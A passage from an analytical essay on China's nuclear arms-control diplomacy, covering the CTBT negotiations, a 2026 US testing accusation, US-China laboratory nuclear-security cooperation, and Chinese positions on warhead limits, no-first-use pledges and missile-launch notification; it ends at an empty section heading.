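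China also wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasts for mining or engineering. Sha argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not give up a promising technology for ever. Almost every other delegation objected that a peaceful device is also a bomb. Many thought China was holding the demand in reserve to trade for something else, but it went on fighting for it after two years, and by then its prestige was at stake. It retreated in stages:

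- It first proposed that only the nuclear-weapon states should conduct such explosions, under international monitoring. India, which had set off what it called a peaceful explosion in 1974, proposed to include itself.
- In the spring of 1996 China offered to accept the general ban if a separate article let the treaty's members permit peaceful explosions by consensus.
- On 6 June it said it could live with a temporary ban.
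- Canada then helped China draft a clause that allows a review conference to consider the question if any member asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and so would a second conference called to amend the treaty.

The treaty thus bans peaceful explosions, and a single objection is enough to keep the ban in place. China got a sentence in the treaty it could show at home, and the Foreign Ministry's *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists it among the treaty's main elements.

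The dispute over "national technical means" was more serious. The term covers the tools a state uses to monitor others, such as satellites and seismometers and, in the broadest reading, intercepted messages and spies. The United States wanted to use any such information to support a request for an inspection. It cited Iraq, whose nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, as proof that an international system could miss things. China wanted inspections to be based only on data from the treaty's own monitoring network, which it wanted to include satellites. Few countries could match American intelligence, and Sha complained that Washington had given itself "a self-assumed mandate as a 'world police'". China also said it had been a victim of false American intelligence, probably referring to the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter that Washington wrongly accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for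 chemical weapons to Iran.

In September 1995 China said it would not accept inspections triggered by national intelligence. It did not get its way, and the final treaty allows the use of national technical means if they are consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law", which negotiators took to exclude espionage. China did receive a statement from the chairman of the negotiations, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, that verification would respect sovereignty.

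China got more of what it wanted on the conditions for the treaty to take legal effect. With Russia and Britain, it insisted that India, Israel and Pakistan would have to join, as well as the five nuclear powers. The treaty therefore needs ratification by 44 named states with nuclear technology. India had already signalled that it would stay out, and the condition has kept the treaty from taking effect ever since. Nine ratifications are still missing, including those of China and the United States.

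### The vote on inspections

Under the treaty, a state that suspects a nuclear test can request an on-site inspection, and a 51-member Executive Council decides whether to approve it. In the spring of 1996, Ramaker proposed that approval require a simple majority. The Americans, who wanted quick access, said they could accept this. Sha said China could not, because sending inspectors into a country was a matter of substance and needed a two-thirds majority. He told the conference that China would be unable to sign the treaty without this change.

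| Rule | Votes needed | Members who can block by voting no or abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (Ramaker's draft) | 26 | 26 |
| Final treaty | 30 | 22 |
| Two-thirds (China's preference) | 34 | 18 |

China feared that the United States and its friends would outvote it. The treaty gives 10 seats to North America and Western Europe and 7 to Eastern Europe. If all 17 voted for an inspection in China, a generous assumption since Russia is in the Eastern European group, they would need 9 more votes under the draft, 13 under the final rule and 17 under China's proposal. Sha lowered his demand to three-fifths after checking that Britain, France and Russia would accept it, and then negotiated with the Americans alone. They settled on 30 votes, slightly less than three-fifths and halfway between the draft's 26 and China's 34. This was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28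 June.

Each side moved by four votes, but the United States had already won the argument about intelligence, and the treaty allows only about a week between a request and the inspectors' arrival. Only a majority of the council can stop an inspection once it has begun. China got a higher voting threshold, penalties for "frivolous or abusive" requests and the right to shield sensitive places unrelated to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan had also wanted inspections to be hard to approve and would have benefited as members. The compromise slightly disadvantaged countries that had nothing to hide and no satellites of their own.

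### Why China signed

Johnston argues in *Social States* that China signed the test ban for the sake of its image. The treaty put China at a greater disadvantage than the United States, and he finds no bribe or threat large enough to outweigh that. He distinguishes three ways an institution can change a government's conduct: the government's diplomats may copy the institution's habits, they may come to believe its arguments, or the government may act to win praise and escape shame. He explains China's signature mainly by the third, because a China that wished to look like a responsible major power couldn't easily be the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers to refuse. In the Chinese account that CISAC summarises, which is compatible with Johnston's, China suspended testing partly to convince others that it would sign, and signed partly to keep up with "the trend of the modern world".

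A less flattering explanation is that China signed because it had finished the testing it needed. It held its last test on 29 July 1996, when the treaty text was nearly complete, and began a moratorium the next day. According to the same Chinese account, China already had an effective force and would keep its weapons reliable without testing. But the leadership had to overrule soldiers and weapons scientists to sign, and they would have had less reason to object if their work had been done.

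Developing countries also pressed China. Many of them saw a test ban as a condition for extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995. Sha told Heilmann that China felt "sandwiched" between the other nuclear powers and the developing world, which tended to regard all five powers as "bad guys". When Sha reached New York for the 1995 conference, he learned that Beijing had decided at the last minute to support an extension of only 25 years. He says he got the decision reversed, partly by arguing that it would be politically wrong to oppose the many developing countries sponsoring indefinite extension. His account flatters him and concerns the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than the test ban, but it suggests which arguments worked in Beijing.

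This kind of pressure had limits. China tested again soon after the 1995 conference and kept insisting that peaceful nuclear explosions be allowed, which most developing countries opposed. Developing countries were also divided, since India, a leader among them, rejected the treaty. One of China's negotiators recalled in China Daily (2014) that the United States, too, had "exerted great pressure upon China".

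Internal Chinese records could help separate these explanations. If China stopped because it had finished its testing, the records should show weapons scientists reporting that they had what they needed, and no further tests on the schedule. Cancelled tests would point towards image or outside pressure. Records of whether the leaders discussed disapproval from the other great powers or from countries such as Egypt and Indonesia would help distinguish between those two. The present evidence suggests that the test programme best explains when China stopped, and that concern for its standing best explains why it signed over the objections of its weapons establishment.

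China's failure to ratify suggests that it wanted to avoid blame more than it believed in the ban for its own sake. It could have ratified alone, but after the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Washington took most of the criticism, so avoiding blame no longer gave China much reason to ratify. Signing also committed China to less than it appeared to, because India's refusal made it unlikely that inspectors would ever have the right to come. China still gave up open testing, and it has kept to that through every later quarrel with Washington. It also hosts stations of the monitoring network. Five seismic and radionuclide stations are now certified, although the first was not certified until December 2016.

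### The accusation of 2026

On 30 October 2025, Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon "to start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that nobody could tell whether he meant explosions or missile flights, and that later statements by his officials didn't settle the question. In its white paper four weeks after Trump's announcement, China said it had "always honored its commitment to the moratorium".

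On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said China had been preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons", but gave no yield for the 2020 test. He also accused China of "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock.

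China's ambassador, Shen Jian, did not answer the charge directly that day, according to GMA Network. The Foreign Ministry answered it on 11 February, when its spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Zhou's *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (2026), in China Daily, repeated this message for foreign readers.

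In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring organisation in Vienna, said the network had detected nothing on that date consistent with a nuclear test. After an American official had given a time and a magnitude of 2.75, Floyd (2026) added in a second statement that the network had picked up "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. These events were far smaller, and the data were not enough to establish their cause. The two statements are consistent, but the first does not rule out a test too small for the network to identify reliably.

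Other evidence has not settled the matter. Liang reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, detected a signal that might fit an explosion or an earthquake and could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Satellite pictures of Lop Nur, the old Chinese test site, were also inconclusive, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*. PISM (2026), a Polish foreign policy institute, infers from the lack of dissent in Congress that the American intelligence was strong, but that is weak evidence for a conclusion.

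Muffling makes a hidden test possible but not easy. American scientists estimated in 2012 that a cavity in hard rock, like that at Lop Nur, could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 400-tonne test would look like one of 10 to 20 tonnes. A 400-tonne test could help China improve a weapon design, whereas an explosion barely above the threshold of a chain reaction would be useful mainly for safety checks and simple designs. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), published in October 2026, describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make muffled tests easier to detect. A few days later, the director of the Arms Control Association said that nobody had independently confirmed the allegation.

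Sha had tried to prevent this kind of accusation, based on American intelligence that others cannot check. The treaty's answer is an on-site inspection, which 30 votes would be enough to approve. Aftershocks and short-lived gases from a test in 2020 would be gone by now, but a cavity and underground radioactivity would remain. Neither Washington nor Beijing can use this procedure, because neither has ratified the treaty. The Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime. China would then have to open a weapons site to foreigners, which it did not offer to do in its 2025 white paper.

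## Nuclear safety and security projects: technical exchange between laboratories

In 1982, long before the accusation of 2026, China let Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, into its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that his hosts also asked him to pass on to Washington a request for help with permissive action links, the locks that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and helped to start the later exchange with China, so he knows it first-hand but is also one of its advocates.

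### A lock for a rival's warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming system until someone enters a code that higher commanders control, so a thief or mutinous officer who has the warhead cannot use it. Some versions disable the weapon after several wrong guesses.

A government has selfish reasons to want its rival's nuclear weapons to have locks that prevent unauthorized use. A missile fired by a rogue officer does as much damage as one ordered by a president, and the victim may retaliate before learning who ordered the launch. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on these locks as an example of making a competitor safer out of self-interest.

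A lock on a nuclear weapon gives little protection if a thief can bypass it with a few wires, so designers place it deep among the parts that arm and fire the weapon. An engineer who explains how to protect the lock may also reveal how those parts work. The country receiving help also takes a risk, since a foreign adviser who understands the lock might know how to jam it. Good locks let a government spread its weapons more widely and keep them readier to fire, so helping a rival with safety can also strengthen its forces.

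The US Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, turned down the request Agnew brought back. Its officials said the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. That was debatable, because the treaty bans helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China is a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. By 1994 scientists at Los Alamos suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

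The same scientists thought that Chinese warheads were less safe than American ones in another way. A weapon is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation of its explosive at any single point produces no significant nuclear yield. Chinese designers did not appear to have made their warheads one-point safe or to have yet adopted explosives that resist fire and impact, and they relied on strict handling procedures.

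### What each side wanted from the exchange

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with little-known ties to the weapons programme, visited Los Alamos in 1978 and spent the next 16 years bringing the Chinese and American sides together. In June 1990, a year after the Tiananmen killings, five Americans toured Lop Nur and several weapons laboratories at Yang's invitation. The Chinese knew that only two were weapons scientists and that the others had links to intelligence. According to Pan in the Foreign Service Journal, what such visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese tests. This is strong evidence that China has sometimes given foreigners access to things that could expose its deterrent.

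In October 1994 Hecker led a group to Mianyang in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The academy gave the visitors a list of eight fields for joint work. The list included safeguards for nuclear materials, but most of the fields were scientific, such as lasers, shock waves and computational physics. The Chinese scientists also said they were interested in making warheads safer.

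Washington authorised much less. In July 1994 the State Department had asked for contacts on arms control and nonproliferation, with other subjects to be added case by case, and officials from six agencies supervised the work. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes what followed. Nancy Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore took part, and their main partners were the weapons academy and the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body. The United States sent no money to China, whereas its much larger programme in Russia was a form of aid.

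| Subject | Chinese position | American position | Result by mid-1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic physics and computing | The academy's main interest | Left out at first | No joint work |
| Warhead safety | Interested | Left out at first | No joint work |
| Protecting nuclear material | Willing | A priority | Joint demonstration |
| Control of nuclear exports | Willing | Approved | Workshop in Beijing, 1997 |
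| Atmospheric modelling for test-ban monitoring | Willing | Approved | Project under way |
| Seismic signals from mining | Two institutes declined | Proposed in 1996 | No joint work |

The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined the seismic project because it feared the data would help outsiders calculate the yields of past explosions. This was a reasonable worry after what the Americans had learned at Lop Nur. The weapons academy also declined, saying the work was outside its responsibilities.

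The workshop on export controls went better. Eighteen scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to hear how American laboratories advise their government on which equipment exports to control. China's cabinet issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. A representative of the academy concluded that the academy should have a similar role in China, because "the government has to listen to us".

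The main project, in July 1998, was a demonstration near Beijing of how to protect, control and account for nuclear material. The two sides equipped a vault-like room containing real nuclear material at the civilian institute. China supplied the room, the material and detectors that measure a sample by its radiation without opening the container. The Americans supplied intrusion sensors, a computer that monitored entry and alarms, and software to account for the material. Together, these systems detect entry and show whether any material is missing. The organisers wanted to persuade Chinese officials and nuclear managers to use such systems in working plants.

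Protecting nuclear materials was a sideline for the weapons academy. Its former head, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on this or related tasks. The academy mainly wanted American science, which fits the expectation that China welcomes safety projects more when they bring knowledge. American officials had some reason for caution, because a laboratory that can no longer conduct nuclear tests needs the physics and computing on the academy's list to keep its warheads working. Hecker argues that Chinese scientists cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories train people and check their computer models against experiments. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Hecker offers this as evidence of Chinese ability, but it also means that a legal exchange could have strengthened China's weapons programme.

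### The Cox Report and China's reply

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. Three years later a House committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, began investigating the transfer of missile technology through commercial satellite launches, then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. It concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee released a public version of its report in May 1999 (U.S. House Select Committee, 1999). This version left out some findings and supporting examples after negotiations with the executive branch, so outsiders could not check all of the evidence.

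On 6 March the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired the suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors accused Lee of moving restricted files to an insecure computer but never charged him with espionage. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. Lee eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised when releasing him. Hecker thinks the plea understated how badly Lee had broken the rules, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

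A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence and found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the value of contacts between laboratories before giving them up.

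The Chinese government replied in July 1999 with *Facts Speak Louder Than Words and Lies Will Collapse by Themselves*, a long rebuttal from the State Council Information Office. In the opening chapter, *Sensational Lies*, officials denied any theft. They said the size, weight and power of the seven warheads in question were already public. The information minister, Zhao Qizheng, had made the same point to reporters by looking up warheads on the internet (Lombardo, 1999, *China Says Nuke Data Is On Web*). Officials also said that three computer codes cited by Cox's committee were ordinary tools for reactor safety and nuclear research. They called it racial discrimination to infer that China must have stolen its designs because it had mastered advanced warheads with so few tests.

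The Chinese denial of theft in general is hard to accept, because published dimensions don't explain the design information that Jeremiah's panel found in Chinese hands. The defence of the exchange itself is much stronger. Chinese officials pointed out that both governments had approved it, that it covered only nonproliferation, arms control and the environment, and that American staff escorted Chinese visitors and kept them out of secure areas. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), written by scientists at Lawrence Livermore, makes the same case and describes elaborate controls from the beginning. The informant came forward in 1995, before the first joint workshops, so the exchange's projects cannot have been the source of that leak, though earlier visits might have been.

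China defended the exchange as legitimate but cut its ties with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. American agencies and members of Congress also discouraged further contact. The Cox Report was released in May 1999, the same month as the embassy bombing in Belgrade, so its effect is hard to isolate. Nuclear safety regulators from the two countries still kept meeting, and one of the heads of the American agency visited China in the spring of 2001.

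### Two conditions for starting again

In January 2004 Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese warhead research, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, favoured resuming, but the Bush administration could agree only to "legal", not to "beneficial". After several attempts, Brooks said the Chinese would have to accept this.

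Hu explained that Qian wouldn't give way because much of the Chinese public had believed the Cox Report. People sneered at the scientists they had once honoured for building China's weapons, and even relatives seemed to think them thieves. The government held a gala and gave out medals to restore their reputation. Qian's conditions would not have required Washington to spend money or reveal secrets, so the dispute was about standing. The weapons academy gave up cooperation it wanted rather than accept the slight.

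The academy also worked with Russian weapons institutes from 1992 until at least 2020, chiefly on science relevant to weapons. Its scientists were evidently willing to work with foreigners on sensitive subjects when the content and terms suited them.

### When states share such technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some nuclear states secure their weapons but held back from others, even when it had an interest in their safety. He compares American decisions about the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and argues that the answer depends on how much the helper has to explain. In the early 1960s, American officials could pass on the basic idea of a coded lock by talking about it. Later systems were more complicated, and much of the necessary knowledge was practical skill that experts could share only by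 working together. They needed enough trust to discuss safety without straying into weapon design. American and Russian laboratories developed such ties in the 1990s, but on Ding's account the ties with China were too weak to support the same kind of help.

Ding's explanation only partly fits the Chinese case. By 1994, scientists had been visiting each other for more than a decade, and Chinese hosts had shown Americans places that few foreigners had seen. Officials in Washington narrowed the programme before the scientists could find out whether they could handle warhead safety together. Weak ties therefore partly resulted from American policy, as well as influencing it. Ding's argument is more persuasive about what happened later, because once contact had stopped, neither laboratory could easily judge what the other needed or would misuse. RAND draws a similar lesson about early contact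 between experts, though for AI it considers risk-management procedures and incident reports safer subjects than technical methods.

### Projects against theft and terrorism

China's weapons scientists mostly stopped taking part in the exchanges after 1999, but its civilian agencies resumed them. In 2005 these agencies and the Americans held a second demonstration of methods for protecting nuclear materials. Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, lists later work on detecting radioactive cargo at the ports of Shanghai and Hong Kong and on training customs officers to recognise goods useful for weapons.

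The Chinese did not see terrorism as a shared danger at first, and when Hecker raised it in 2004, his colleagues replied that it was not a problem in China. He changed their minds over several visits and through workshops on the September 11 attacks and on nuclear material left behind at the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The 2008 Olympics then gave the two countries a specific place to protect and a deadline. Before the Games, they improved security at sites near the venues that held radioactive sources and removed thousands of unneeded sources from other sites.

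The largest joint project was a nuclear security training centre on the outskirts of Beijing. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao's governments signed the agreement to build it in January 2011. The United States promised equipment and expertise, according to Physics Today's *US—China nuclear cooperation* (2011), and the designers based the testing facilities largely on those at Sandia. The centre opened in March 2016. China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center runs it and trains people from across the Asia-Pacific to test alarms, detect intruders, respond to armed attacks and stop smuggling.

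China and the United States also worked together to convert reactors in Africa to safer fuel. China had supplied Ghana and Nigeria with small research reactors that each ran on about a kilogram of uranium enriched to roughly 90 per cent, which is suitable for weapons. One core holds far too little for a bomb, but a thief could add it to material from elsewhere. Chinese and American specialists, working with the International Atomic Energy Agency, developed a replacement core with uranium enriched to about 13 per cent, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Ghana's reactor switched in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018, and the old fuel went back to China. The Nigerian fuel left in December 2018, during a trade war and in the year that Washington sharply restricted civil nuclear exports to China. Evidently, a narrow project with a definite end could continue during a dispute that stopped broader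 cooperation.

Such projects required fewer concessions from both governments than work on warhead safety did. Better fences, detectors and accounting for nuclear material do little to improve missiles, and smugglers threaten both countries in much the same way. Neither government had to admit that its own weapons were unsafe. In Africa, China knew the reactors and could take back the fuel, while the Americans had long experience of converting other reactors. Each had something the other lacked, so China did not have to accept the role of pupil. The Jamestown Foundation's *China-US WMD Cooperation* describes extensive quiet work of this kind against terrorists and would-be nuclear states while other security disputes attracted more attention.

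A focus on third parties even brought some weapons scientists back to technical exchange. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarises a series of technical projects that Stanford University ran between 2014 and 2020. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the weapons academy's institute in Beijing, which works on warhead design and arms control. The analysts studied nuclear terrorism and ways to trace stolen material. The academy could take part because the host was a university. Chinese participants in the official projects had instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab".

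### What remains in 2026

The Beijing centre is still open, but strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit working to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Hecker calls technical and military nuclear cooperation "essentially nonexistent" now. Suspicion of the laboratories has also returned in Congress, where a recent committee report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research for military purposes.

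Experts still meet unofficially. NTI, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Chinese state body that runs the centre held a dialogue there on 28 and 29 July 2026, as part of a series that began in 2018. Participants discussed security rules for small reactors and the use of AI to detect intruders and track material. According to Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, they agreed that people must stay involved in every AI-supported decision inside a nuclear facility, and that armed forces should never attack such facilities.

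None of this binds either government, but the participants agreed to work towards the 2027 review of the international convention on protecting nuclear material. At that multilateral review, Beijing and Washington could support the same measures without first reviving their bilateral programme.

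## Warhead limits and strategic talks: what China refuses, and why

China has never accepted a treaty that caps its warheads. Such a treaty may shrink an arsenal, which better locks and alarms at nuclear sites do not. The United States agreed to caps with the Soviet Union and then with Russia over about half a century. The last treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and expired on 5 February 2026. Washington wants China included in whatever replaces it. Chinese officials usually answer that their arsenal is too small, but this reason explains some of their refusals better than others.

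### Three arsenals and three kinds of limit

In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China had about 620 usable warheads in January 2026 and Russia about 4,400. Their figures imply about 3,700 for the United States. Three simple limits, invented here for illustration, would affect these arsenals very differently.

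| Warheads | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Equal ceiling of 1,000 | Cuts 2,700 | Cuts 3,400 | May add 380 |
| Each country halves its stockpile | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 |
| Freeze at current levels | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

China objects to both halving and freezing nuclear arsenals because either would put it at a disadvantage. Halving would preserve the American lead of six to one and leave China with fewer weapons to survive an attack. A freeze would constrain China the most, because its arsenal is growing fastest. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If that forecast is right, a freeze would mean forgoing about 380 of them.

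China's refusal of an equal ceiling is harder to explain. A ceiling of 1,000 warheads would let China expand its stockpile by more than 60 per cent, while the United States would have to give up almost three-quarters of its own. Washington is unlikely to offer that, but a higher ceiling would restrict China even less. The drawback for China would be inspection. New START required the United States and Russia to list their bases and launchers and to accept up to 18 inspections a year.

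How China compares with the United States and Russia also depends on what a treaty counts. The United States and Russia each have more than 1,700 deployed warheads, according to SIPRI estimates reported by The News. China may have no more than 34, because it stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles. A treaty modeled on New START would therefore miss most of China's arsenal. To cover the rest, negotiators would have to count stored warheads, which no American-Russian treaty has done. If they instead counted launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, China would come first, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had more of these launchers in January 2026 than either the United States or Russia.

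A ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons would limit China's arsenal indirectly. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) says that China's existing stocks might support about 1,000 warheads by 2030, but that a much larger force would need new material. The United States has plenty left over from the Cold War. China says it supports a ban if all the key countries take part and negotiate it at the Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017.

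### How secrecy protects a small force

A country that intends to strike only in retaliation needs some of its weapons to survive the first attack. The number that reach the attacker equals the number the country started with, multiplied by the share that survive and the share of those that get past the attacker's defences.

Chinese strategists can sincerely call disclosure destabilising, because it could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. Suppose that China had 100 warheads able to reach the United States, that ten would survive a surprise attack, and that American defences would stop half of those. Five would arrive, enough to deter almost any president. If declarations and inspections helped the attacker find more of the missiles, so that only two warheads survived, one would arrive. That might still deter an American president, but Chinese leaders could fear that it wouldn't,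 and in a crisis they might be tempted to fire before they lost their weapons.

Hiding the total number of missiles also helps. An attacker who has found 98 missiles may think it has found nearly all of them if it knows there are 100, but it cannot be sure if there might be 150. Washington and Moscow could be more open because each had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines whose positions at sea they never had to disclose.

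### What changes as the arsenal grows

If China had 1,000 warheads instead of 100, and only two in a hundred survived an attack and defences stopped half of those, ten would still arrive, twice as many as from the small, well-hidden force. This calculation is simplified, since the survival rate would depend on where China kept its weapons and how many of its own the attacker could spare. But the critics' main point, that China needs to hide less as its arsenal grows, is right.

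China's three new missile fields contain about 320 silos, all visible in commercial satellite images. The silos protect the force mainly by their number, since an attacker who aimed two warheads at each would use 640, more than a third of all the warheads the United States has deployed. Secrecy also helps, because the attacker doesn't know which silos are full. The Pentagon thinks China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields by 2025. But China could publish a national warhead total without revealing which silos to hit. The United States disclosed that it had 3,748 warheads in September 2023 without saying where each one was.

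China is also working on radars and satellites to detect an attack early. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, the government listed "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it was improving. The Arms Control Association interprets this as stopping short of confirming an American intelligence claim that China is preparing its silo-based missiles to launch before incoming warheads hit them. A force that can launch before it is hit depends less on concealment and more on accurate warning, which gives both countries a stronger reason to talk about false alarms.

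Chinese officials reply that the Pentagon exaggerates, and they have some grounds for suspicion. In 1984 an American intelligence agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was in the low 200s. More recently, the Pentagon projected in 2022 that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, but it has since dropped that figure from its annual reports, and in 2025 it noted that production had slowed. Even 1,500 would be less than half the present American stockpile. However, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, the Chinese government has barely acknowledged building the silos. A defence ministry spokesman repeated in July 2026 that China keeps its forces at "the minimum level required for national security", according to Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026). Beijing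 has never said what that level is, so the phrase could describe an arsenal of 200 or 1,000 warheads.

China's more serious reply concerns missile defence, because it affects the last step of the calculation, which is how many warheads would get through. Beijing's main complaint is about Golden Dome, Donald Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors in space. The Pentagon had awarded 18 contracts for prototype interceptors by December 2025. Silos and submarines last for decades, so Chinese planners have to think about the defences of the 2040s as well as today's.

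This worry is reasonable, but it could continue indefinitely, since the United States can always improve its defences. It is also hard to reconcile with the expert view, reported by Rust, that building extra missiles and decoys costs much less than shooting them down. If so, China can expect to keep its deterrent whatever Washington builds, and it has less to fear from a limit that allows for some growth. Concern about missile defence and survival still justifies hiding the positions of submarines and mobile launchers, but it does little to justify silence about the force's current or intended size.

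### Promises about use

China prefers to limit what governments may do with nuclear weapons. Since its first test in 1964, it has pledged never to use them first, and it wants the other nuclear powers to make the same pledge. In January 1994 it sent a draft no-first-use treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Russia and China exchanged no-first-use pledges that year. In June 1998 the United States agreed only that it and China would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. All five powers made a similar statement on targeting in May 2000.

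China tried again in July 2024 with a working paper for a meeting of Non-Proliferation Treaty members. According to China's State Council Information Office, China proposed either a treaty or a political statement on mutual no first use. The statement would have been a smaller request because it would not need ratification.

American officials have long objected that nobody can verify a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The same missile can be used to retaliate or to strike first, so inspectors could count every weapon without learning when its owner would fire it. A leader could also break the pledge within minutes.

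The Chinese government answers by pointing to its behaviour. It says it has never threatened another country with nuclear weapons and has the most "stable, consistent and predictable" policy of the five nuclear-weapon states. China's practice of storing warheads away from missiles is better evidence than either statement, because a country planning a surprise attack would want its weapons ready. Outsiders can observe some of this, though imperfectly. But the evidence is getting weaker as China changes its practices. Kristensen and Korda think China may now keep a few warheads on submarines or with mobile units during exercises, and early warning combined with loaded silos would weaken the evidence further.

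The American objection isn't wholly consistent either. The United States accepted the 1998 promise about targeting although nobody could verify it and crews can retarget a missile quickly. Washington gave up almost nothing by making that promise, but it would give up a great deal by pledging no first use, because it tells Japan, South Korea and its European allies that it might use nuclear weapons to defend them even against a conventional attack. The Chinese government opposes these guarantees. Its 2025 white paper again rejected the argument that American protection keeps allies from building their own bombs, as Tong Zhao noted in remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association. A mutual pledge would be an uneven trade because it would take away an option that Washington values and China says it gave up in 1964, though this would fit China's demand that the stronger side give up more.

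### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice of a missile test is a confidence-building measure that need not reveal where a country bases its missiles. China has a formal agreement with Russia on notifying launches but none with the United States, which it informs when it chooses to. In September 2024 it told Washington, Paris and some others before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, which Kristensen and colleagues call a surprise. It did not tell Japan or the Philippines, which are much nearer.

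Notification went less smoothly for the next such test, on 6 July 2026, when a Chinese submarine fired a missile carrying a dummy warhead more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. China's defence ministry cited its advance notice as proof of openness. The State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). A 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow requires at least 24 hours' notice. Japan, Australia and New Zealand also had little warning, according to MarineLink's *China Alarms Other Pacific Powers With Missile Test* (2026).

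On 11 August the United States and other countries raised the matter at the Conference on Disarmament and called for states to follow the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary launch-notification arrangement that China has not joined. The Foreign Ministry accused them of "hypocrisy and double standards" and of abusing the conference, according to People's Daily's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, also asked them to "create conditions necessary" for arms control dialogue.

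The July notice had some value, because a few hours are enough to prevent a false alarm if the message reaches the right people. But governments cannot easily clear ships and aircraft from the area in that time, and China has not accepted an obligation to give notice if it still decides each time whom to tell and when. The agreement with Russia shows that Chinese officials don't object to such an obligation in itself. Russia has seven times as many warheads as China, so a difference in arsenal size cannot be the obstacle either. The obstacle is most likely the political relationship.

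### The talks of 2023 and arms for Taiwan

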